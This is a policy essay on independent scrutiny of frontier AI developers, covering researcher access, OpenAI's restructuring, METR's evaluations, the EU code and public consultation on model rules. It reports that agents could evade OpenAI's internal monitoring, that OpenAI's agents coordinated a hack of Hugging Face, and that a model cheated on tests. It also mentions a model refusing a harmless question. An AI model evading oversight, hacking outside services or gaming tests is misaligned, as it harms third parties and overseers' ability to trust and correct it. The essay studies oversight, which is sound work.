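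These accounts come from Ai2's website, where it naturally features its successes. Frontier models are probably similar enough to Ai2's in basic design and pre-training that the findings about memory apply to them too. The findings about behaviour are less safe to generalise, because frontier developers do far more reinforcement learning than Ai2 can afford and keep their methods secret. Someone would have to repeat the experiments inside a frontier company to find out whether those findings hold.

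### Access to company models

Most academics study frontier models as customers do, by sending in questions and reading the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give approved researchers free credits for this, up to $1,000 each in OpenAI's case. That is enough for a decent study of bias or of how easily a model's safeguards fail. But researchers with credits still can't see the weights or the training data, which Ai2 argues outsiders need to assess a developer's safety claims.

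A company can also withdraw the model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would switch off Codex, a programming model that about a hundred academic papers had used. After complaints, it kept Codex available to researchers, who could repeat their own experiments only because OpenAI agreed to this.

Companies could allow deeper access without handing over their secrets. A researcher would send an experiment to a secure computer that holds the model and get back the results but not the weights. Northeastern University already runs a service like this for open-weight models, with NSF money. Frontier developers would have to pay staff to run such a service and check that the results didn't leak anything valuable, but the cost would be small compared with what they spend on computing. Evaluators under contract to a developer sometimes get more than ordinary access, but on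 terms the developer agrees to.

Testing without an agreement carries legal risks. AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get round a product's safeguards, which is what a safety tester has to try. A company that objects can close the tester's account, and it might sue for breach of contract or under American anti-hacking laws. The image company Midjourney, for example, suspended an artist who was showing that its product could reproduce scenes from films.

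In 2024 Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and more than 20 colleagues asked AI companies for two promises, which they called safe harbours. Under the legal one, companies would not sue over good-faith research if the researchers protected people's privacy and reported flaws responsibly. Under the technical one, companies would not suspend researchers' accounts, and an independent body such as a university could decide who qualifies.

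Anyone caught attacking a company's model could claim to be a researcher. Requiring researchers to register beforehand would deal with most of these cases, but it wouldn't protect an amateur who stumbles on a serious flaw. A company could perhaps protect such people afterwards if they reported the flaw promptly and hadn't harmed anyone.

A company can also take back its promise, and the promise doesn't bind prosecutors. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether it covers tests for racial bias, which aren't about security in the usual sense. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for AI safety researchers, partly because it thought their main problem was companies' terms of service rather than copyright law. A statute could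 override those terms and protect researchers, including those whose findings a company most wants to suppress.

### Company money and company jobs

Much independent research relies on support from the companies it is meant to be independent of. Ai2's largest current project, a $152 million effort to build open models for science, gets $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia, according to NSF. In November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn one of Google's weather models into an open tool for projecting climate change (Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model into a*). The MIT group behind the Brookings essay on industry's influence also has grants from Microsoft and IBM.

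That essay is quite critical of industry, so the grants evidently didn't determine its conclusions. Nvidia's money also seems less worrying than a frontier developer's would be, because Nvidia sells chips and gains when more people build models. The greater danger is probably that nobody proposes a study the sponsor would dislike, rather than that the sponsor changes a result. In medicine, where there is much more evidence about industry funding, company-funded drug trials reach favourable conclusions more often than other trials.

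Jobs may give companies more influence than grants do. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 to work on frontier-scale AI, and its board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". At least ten former Ai2 staff, including Farhadi, went to Microsoft (GeekWire). They included six of the roughly 30 core contributors listed in the Olmo 3 report.

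A change in Ai2's funding was also a cause. Its main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions, was replacing an annual grant with money for individual proposals. People with knowledge of the change told GeekWire they expected the new arrangement to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A charity can thus change a laboratory's direction as much as a company can, and no law requires it to consult anyone first.

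Ai2 continued its work after these departures. Its new computing cluster started operating in May, and the training software and the Olmicro models followed in the autumn. Having published everything probably helped Ai2, because the people who left could not take the data and code with them. They did take their experience of handling problems in training runs, much of which their successors have to learn by training models themselves.

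The Brookings essay suggests copying the Canada Research Chairs, which pay extra to keep leading academics in universities. A chair can't match an offer from Meta, but some researchers would accept less money for the freedom to choose their questions and publish the answers, if they also had enough chips. Public programmes usually fund salaries and chips separately and for a few years at a time. Ai2's science project has money for five years from 2025, so the institute will soon need to look for another grant.

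## What can non-profit groups find out and change?

Ai2 can study AI by training its own models, but most civil-society groups have to influence companies that have no obligation to them. They can test products, publicise faults, comment on proposed government rules, and ask officials to use legal powers that the groups lack. In the most ambitious recent attempt, charities and former employees tried to stop OpenAI's restructuring in a dispute over who would control the company. They failed, but the final terms were much better than those OpenAI had first proposed.

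### OpenAI's plan to end non-profit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, but the non-profit's board controlled that company and could put the mission ahead of profit. Investors' returns were capped, and any profit above the cap would go to the non-profit. OpenAI also reserved AGI for the non-profit to govern, so Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

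In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace this structure with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The corporation would run the business, while the non-profit would keep some shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. Half of a planned $40 billion investment from the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on the change.

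Critics argued that OpenAI's non-profit could not simply sell its control over AGI. If its purpose was to make AGI safe, giving up that control would mean abandoning its purpose, even if it got a fair price and spent the money on hospitals. In April 2025 a campaign called Not For Private Gain, whose supporters included former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. A coalition of charities called EyesOnOpenAI also campaigned against it.

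OpenAI (2025) replied to a petition from its critics in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It said it was meeting its legal obligations and pointed out that Elon Musk was already making some of the petition's arguments in court. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, so the company had some reason to be suspicious.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The campaigners needed the attorneys general because American law generally leaves it to the state, not members of the public, to sue a charity for neglecting its purpose. OpenAI was a Delaware non-profit with its headquarters and charitable assets in California, so either state could have taken it to court and delayed the restructuring, putting SoftBank's investment at risk.

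In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. The two attorneys general accepted a revised plan that October. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the non-profit the sole right to appoint the new company's directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety and security committee of the non-profit's board can order changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

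Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares this result with the original proposal. The table lists the main things the campaigners wanted to preserve.

| What campaigners wanted | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| The non-profit controls the company | No | It appoints the directors and can block decisions on safety and security |
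| Attorneys general can supervise OpenAI's conduct | Hardly at all | Yes, over the non-profit's use of its powers and the promises in the agreements |
| Most directors are independent | No requirement | Yes, but the company's board decides who counts as independent |
| The non-profit governs AGI | No | No |
| OpenAI stops competing and helps if a safer project is close to AGI | Not mentioned | Kept as a published principle, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
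| Profits above a cap go to the non-profit | No, but a stake reportedly worth $30 billion | No, but a stake worth $130 billion and a right to more shares |

The campaigners gained the most on safety and the least on money and AGI. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to the charity's mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was illusory, and experts cited in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) saw many ways the for-profit company could end up in charge.

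Their best evidence was the overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the non-profit except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. A director might approve a revenue target as a member of the company's board, then decide as a member of the non-profit's board whether to delay the model that would meet it. The agreement requires annual training on these separate duties, which seems a weak remedy for a conflict of this size. It also gave the non-profit a year to have at least one more director who served on its board alone.

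Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The non-profit's right to extra shares takes effect only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The non-profit's 26% stake was worth $130 billion, which values the company at $500 billion and puts the target at roughly $5 trillion. A committee that halts a profitable model would make that target harder to reach.

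Weissman's word is still too strong. Under the December 2024 plan, a safety committee would have had no legal basis for stopping a release. Now it has one, and if it does nothing, an attorney general can ask why. Bonta's office can also meet senior executives every quarter, and OpenAI must give it 21 days' notice before any change that would weaken the non-profit's control. All this depends on the attorneys general staying interested. They are elected officials with many other cases, and OpenAI brings a lot of money and jobs to California.

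### How much did the campaign matter?

The campaigners were not solely responsible for OpenAI's change of plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review well before the open letter. The review took more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her office's account, reprinted in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on OpenAI.

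OpenAI said it changed its plan in May 2025 after hearing from civic leaders and the attorneys general. The campaigners had also spent months explaining to busy state lawyers which details of an unusual company mattered. Promises in OpenAI's charter, such as the one to help a safer competitor, could easily have been dropped in a negotiation about share prices. A lawyer in Jennings's office later described the charter as one of the key concessions. Most plausibly, the officials would have demanded something anyway, and the campaign influenced what they demanded.

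### The subpoenas

While the states were reviewing the plan, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal orders to produce documents or give evidence) to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that one of the groups, Encode, had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing its critics.

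Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, denied taking Musk's money. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was one of the people behind Not For Private Gain's statement. He said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home, and that it demanded his messages about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, objected publicly.

Asking about funding was reasonable, since a competitor would have an obvious motive to pay for criticism. Messages about a state bill are much harder to connect with Musk's case. Even a justified subpoena is far harder to afford for a group with a handful of staff than for a company worth $500 billion. The campaign survived, but a smaller group might decide that challenging the next restructuring is not worth the legal fees.

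### METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring

The safety committee that the states preserved needs to know what is happening inside the company to use its powers well. In 2026, outside evaluators became one of the committee's sources of information.

The best known of these evaluators is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI uses them heavily in its own work and runs a system to monitor them for unintended behaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, spent three weeks in July and August trying to work out how an agent could evade that system.

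The AI safety group METR could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, including the instructions and settings of its internal monitoring system, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. It found several weaknesses that an AI agent could in principle have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI's staff received a 61-page report, and the public got a shorter account on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI said it had since patched all the flaws affecting the safeguards it uses, but METR had not checked the fixes.

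The review found problems that OpenAI's staff had missed or not yet fixed, and the company acted on them. This was a real change, though as easy a case as IBM's repair of its face-analysis product. The lack of follow-up is a more serious weakness, since the public has only OpenAI's word that the repairs were adequate.

METR has also investigated an accident. In July, OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, over several days. OpenAI first planned to give investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient. Unlike air accident investigators, they needed an invitation to return. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days' work by three people.

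### Who pays evaluators, and what can a company refuse?

METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, with some support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It says it has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. But the companies do give it significant free use of their models, which would be expensive to replace.

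Companies have more control over non-profits' access to models and what they publish than over their funding. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. The summary still reported that METR had caught the model cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had examined in the same set-up. OpenAI therefore approved at least one embarrassing result, but readers can't know what else METR would have reported if it hadn't needed approval.

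METR has had better terms for other reports. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let it test their best internal models. The companies could decide which confidential evidence was made public, but METR (2026) says they had no editorial control. The report also states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. This is a good compromise because readers at least learn whether missing evidence matters.

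In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, as Anthropic had already promised to do. Two months later OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards existed for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

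The terms of access vary by group. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project by Transluce, a non-profit, on the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part, decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material, and can ask them to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

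Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a longer project, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. Its terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR adds that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. That rule would discourage employees who think managers are ignoring a problem, the people evaluators most need to hear from.

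Some of these limits are sensible. A developer can't let visitors publish its trade secrets or a working method of attack. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication, which is normal practice in computer security. The ban on discussing unreleased models is harder to accept, because this summer's accidents happened before release.

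Two provisions soften the ban. Transluce and Apollo can tell the public what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected their conclusions, and Transluce will give its complete findings to the non-profit's safety committee. The committee, which has the power to halt a dangerous internal model, should therefore learn about one even if the public never does. Campaigners fought to preserve this committee, and it will be much more useful than it would have been without those findings.

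In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also argues that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess or be financially dependent on them.

Gyges (2026) answers the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, with a flat no. He criticises METR for having too few staff, social ties to the people it examines, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares an office building with some of those employees. Gyges argues the rules for financial auditors would disqualify some of METR's people.

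He is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The point about social ties is fair too, though nearly everyone who understands these systems well has worked or studied with people at the companies. Excluding them all might leave evaluators who were independent but easy to fool. METR could instead keep people from assessing companies where they have close friends.

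An evaluator without authority can still have influence if it is free to publish, because its findings can reach people who do have authority. A METR report in November about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. The US deadline for outside auditors will increase demand for groups like METR.

### The European code of practice

Testing and complaints begin after a company has made its plans. Groups can influence companies earlier by helping to write the rules, as they tried to do with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act sets broad duties for developers, and the code explains in detail how they can comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance with the law in some other way.

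Nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting process in autumn 2024. They included AI developers, businesses that use their models, academics, copyright holders and civil-society groups. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Everyone else could send comments and attend meetings but had no vote. Between November 2024 and July 2025 the chairs produced three drafts and a final version.

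Successive drafts of the code gave less weight to discrimination, which was a loss for some groups. The first draft included large-scale discrimination on the main list of systemic risks, beside cyberattacks and loss of control. By the third draft it had moved to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. The final code names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Groups worried about catastrophes could be fairly satisfied with this list, but civil rights groups could not.

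The code also calls for these developers to bring in independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. This helps organisations like METR get involved, though a company might be tempted to put little effort into finding a qualified evaluator.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that the largest developers had privileged access. The developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most civil-society groups joined large online meetings where they could do little more than submit questions and vote for the ones they liked.

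There was a practical case for the workshops, since only the developers know what a given test would cost them or whether it is possible. But separate meetings also let companies argue against a rule with nobody there to contradict them. The companies also had leverage that no change to the meetings would have removed, because a voluntary code needs their signatures and they could threaten to withhold them. Meta did refuse to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. If a civil-rights group withdrew, the code would lose some legitimacy but would still work.

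The Code of Practice's rules on sharing information suggest that businesses building on AI models had more influence over it than the public did. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign must normally give these businesses the necessary documentation within 14 days, but the code only recommends releasing it to the public.

It is hard to show that any one group changed the code, because the chairs received hundreds of written comments on the drafts and several groups often asked for the same thing. On this evidence, civil society was consulted but had much less power over the code than the campaigners had over OpenAI, which two officials could threaten to sue.

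In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, commented on draft rules for how the European Commission can inspect models. The draft would let the Commission's evaluators see a model's weights and have every level of access that a developer gives its employees. The institute supported this and cited METR's published experience as evidence that testing from outside misses some risks. Evaluators who publish the difficulties they face can therefore help regulators claim powers that the evaluators themselves lack.

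### Whom do these groups represent?

Nobody elected METR, Encode or the Future of Life Institute, but they can fairly answer that nobody elected OpenAI's directors either, and that a group doesn't need a public mandate to report a fault in a monitoring system. Representation matters much more when a group claims to know what the public wants. In the dispute over the European code, groups worried about discrimination and groups worried about loss of control could both claim to speak for the public, but wanted developers to spend their effort on different things.

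The groups with the most staff and expertise tend to have rich donors. Epoch AI, whose estimates of compute and cost appear throughout debates about concentration, received $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. The foundation's main funders are Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute received $10 million from Musk in 2015, and in 2021 it received cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

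Donors decide which concerns get a well-staffed research group. A tenants' union that objects to landlords using AI to screen applicants, for example, is unlikely to receive $22.7 million. None of this shows that a donor dictated a finding. Epoch AI publishes its larger donations, so readers can judge for themselves, and a group with one generous donor may be freer to criticise companies than one that needs consulting contracts.

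An essay in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropy too unpredictable to support independent assessment, and proposes that the frontier companies pay into a common fund. Each assessor would then depend less on the company it assesses. However, under this proposal the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the developers created, would start the fund. If the developers also decided who got the money, an assessor that was too strict with one of them might still lose its income. A compulsory fee, with a public body choosing the assessors, would be safer.

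OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is becoming one of the largest potential donors. It has committed $25 billion to health research and to technical work to protect society from AI's dangers, in addition to a $50 million fund for non-profit groups. Not For Private Gain warns that the foundation might avoid paying for research that could reveal risks in OpenAI's models. The foundation could reduce that danger by letting an independent panel award the safety grants, since some of the groups best placed to criticise OpenAI may otherwise have to ask its owner for money.

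## Can ordinary people help decide how AI systems behave?

Companies and governments can ask people directly what they want from AI, instead of relying only on campaign groups, which often claim to know. Pollsters ask every month. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and asked members of the public to write or judge rules for their models, though both companies kept the right to ignore the answers.

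### What people tell pollsters

In a late-September survey of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China, which is Donald Trump's main argument against slowing down.

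The wording of the question matters less than one might expect. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) describes a February survey that let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Still, 63% said "too quickly" and only 19% said the pace was about right. The extra option seems to have attracted people who would otherwise have called the pace acceptable.

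Polls show less clearly whom people want in charge. In the September survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Yet in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 49% would have wanted standards while doubting the government's ability to regulate. The word "independent" may be popular because it names no party or company, but someone would still have to appoint the body that sets the standards.

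These polls are good evidence of what people worry about, but they are a poor way to make a decision, because a developer can't tell from "too fast" whether to delay its next model by a month or by three years, or what to do if a rival won't wait. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) adds only that Americans want to slow development without stopping it. Respondents can also call every goal very important, since they don't have to give anything up. And many people answer without knowing much about the subject. In a March survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 53% said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI. People can know that they want to keep their jobs without understanding AI, but they probably need some help to choose between two safety rules.

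### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic tried to consult the public in a way that would produce something more usable than a poll. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, it set out to replace the principles its employees had written for its Claude models with principles written by the public. The employees had borrowed from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic already used their list, called a constitution, in a training method called Constitutional AI. During training, the model produces two responses to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle. Thousands of these choices then steer the reinforcement learning.

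*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, though the firm's tools did not allow matching by race. In early trials, people who knew nothing about AI had sent in confused or irrelevant suggestions, so the team admitted only those who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. This made the sample closer to a cross-section of Americans who already followed AI. The team assumed the screening would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently read about generative AI and discussed it.

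Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and participants had to vote 30 times before adding their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed about three quarters of the statements. Most of the grounds were uncontroversial, such as duplication, nonsense or abuse, but others took more judgement. The moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because chatbots in 2023 could not report anything. The public therefore did not get to vote on whether an AI company should call the police, a question that later divided OpenAI's staff before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

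### Which statements survived

To choose among the remaining 275 statements, the researchers did not simply count votes. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement *s* then received a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated chances that a random member of each group would agree:

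GAC(*s*) = *P*(agree | group A) × *P*(agree | group B)

Suppose 98% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Nearly four fifths of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.39. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with scores 0.74. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so only the second statement gets in.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. This is partly wrong, since the smaller group could block what the larger one wanted, but the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. If a religious minority makes up a tenth of each group, and all its members reject a statement that everybody else accepts, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and goes into the constitution.

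The cut-off came from Anthropic's constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly because they feared that training might fail with a list of a very different length. If Anthropic's employees had written a longer constitution, more of the public's ideas would have been included.

Some of the rejected statements had few supporters, such as "AI should be an ordained minister". Others failed because the two groups disagreed. Under one, the AI would have put the common good above individual rights, and under another, individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were left out. The researchers reported high consensus, and the votes support this for most statements. But a filter that removes disputed statements will always produce a constitution people largely agree on. It also leaves the model with no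 guidance on the disputes, where public input might be most valuable.

Finally, the team merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". Anthropic's own account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, openly acknowledges how many such decisions the team made. The team was still unsure that it had made the right choice about whether to delete duplicates, which had also shown what many people cared about.

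### What the public's model was like

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of its principles described desired behavior than behavior to avoid.

The researchers trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Early versions might respond to "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses, a problem the team fixed by reducing the weight on harmlessness. The table gives some results for the final versions. The last two rows are Elo ratings, a scoring system used in chess, calculated here from which model's answers people preferred.

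| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School maths (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Huang and colleagues describe the gap in harmlessness as barely statistically significant, while Anthropic reported no significant difference. The gap is small either way, since a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with one of the largest improvements on disability. Public input may therefore have made the model a little fairer without making it noticeably worse.

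The model also behaved differently in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think it was real, whereas the other model refused to answer. It declined to give an opinion on political questions more often, which is apparently what the public had asked for. As a result, its answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every part of the political spectrum.

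This evidence of public control is weaker than it looks because the researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution. They also used the same training prompts for both models. Anthropic later considered this a probable mistake because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts.

Anthropic never promised to use the public's constitution in its products, and it did not adopt the whole document. In March 2024 it announced that Claude 3's constitution included one principle from the exercise, on being accessible to people with disabilities.

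### OpenAI asks people in 19 countries

The Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution, is a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. About a third lived in the United States, and all participants had to be able to read English.

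Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. They did not read the Spec. This was a good idea because almost everybody agrees that an AI should be "fair", but they start to disagree when they see what a fair answer to a particular question looks like. However, OpenAI picked the prompts, and nobody could raise a subject the company had left out.

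To find out where people disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. That figure may be unreliable because earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

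Researchers and an AI model then turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives examples:

- OpenAI accepted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the politician, party or campaign, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics.
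- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
- It put off allowing erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported this and OpenAI had no objection in principle, but it wanted to work out safeguards first.

OpenAI was probably right to refuse on political content. Someone who judges a single persuasive message in isolation can't see the effect of a campaign sending ten million, each written for its reader. If the vote had been binding, people would have approved a risk that nobody had shown them. This supports informing participants better as well as leaving the decision to OpenAI. The company did not explain its refusal to the participants, or even check with them whether the amendments it drafted were what they had meant.

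OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public can influence the model's default behavior more easily than its firm limits. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says this kind of exercise helps "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That is a strong claim for a survey whose results the company may decline to adopt.

### The 2026 follow-up

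In January 2026 OpenAI published more of the same participants' responses. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how people had also rated criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict for each prompt.

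One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants wanted facts and a neutral tone, and some wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The request for Islamic context had a positive average rating, but it conflicted with a request to avoid religious commentary, and the short version omits it. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. The people who know most about the subject were unlikely to be in the sample, since most Senegalese don't read English.

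A second study with 982 people tested whether the criteria predicted which new answers people would like. Given two answers, an individual preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, on about 75% of comparisons, as you would expect when people disagree with one another.

Personal settings can resolve some of these disagreements. If one user wants blunt answers and another wants gentle ones, the company can offer both. But when the behaviour affects someone else, such as a voter who receives a tailored political message, the same rule has to apply to every user, and it will disappoint some people.

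### What a citizens' assembly adds

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them. A citizens' assembly is designed to provide that discussion. The organisers send invitations to randomly chosen people and draw lots among those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners on different sides, question them, debate in small groups led by a trained facilitator, and vote on recommendations. This usually takes several weekends.

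Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April 2024 and produced a report on how Europe should handle the technology. The report was advisory and came too late to influence the most important decision, the EU's AI Act. Negotiators had agreed on the text in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, while the panel was still meeting.

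Ireland's assembly on abortion had far more effect. Its 99 members met over five weekends in 2016 and 2017 and recommended removing most of the country's constitutional restrictions. A parliamentary committee studied their proposals, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 two thirds of voters agreed. Even so, the assembly's recommendations were not binding. They mattered because politicians wanted help with a question they found too politically risky to settle alone, and because the public then voted on it.

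Assemblies have their own weaknesses. Whoever picks the experts can bias the result, and sixty people will include few members of any small minority, perhaps none. People who give up three weekends may also differ from those who decline. But an assembly would have been much better placed than OpenAI's participants to weigh the dangers of tailored political messages, because someone could have explained those dangers to its members.

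### Consultation or power?

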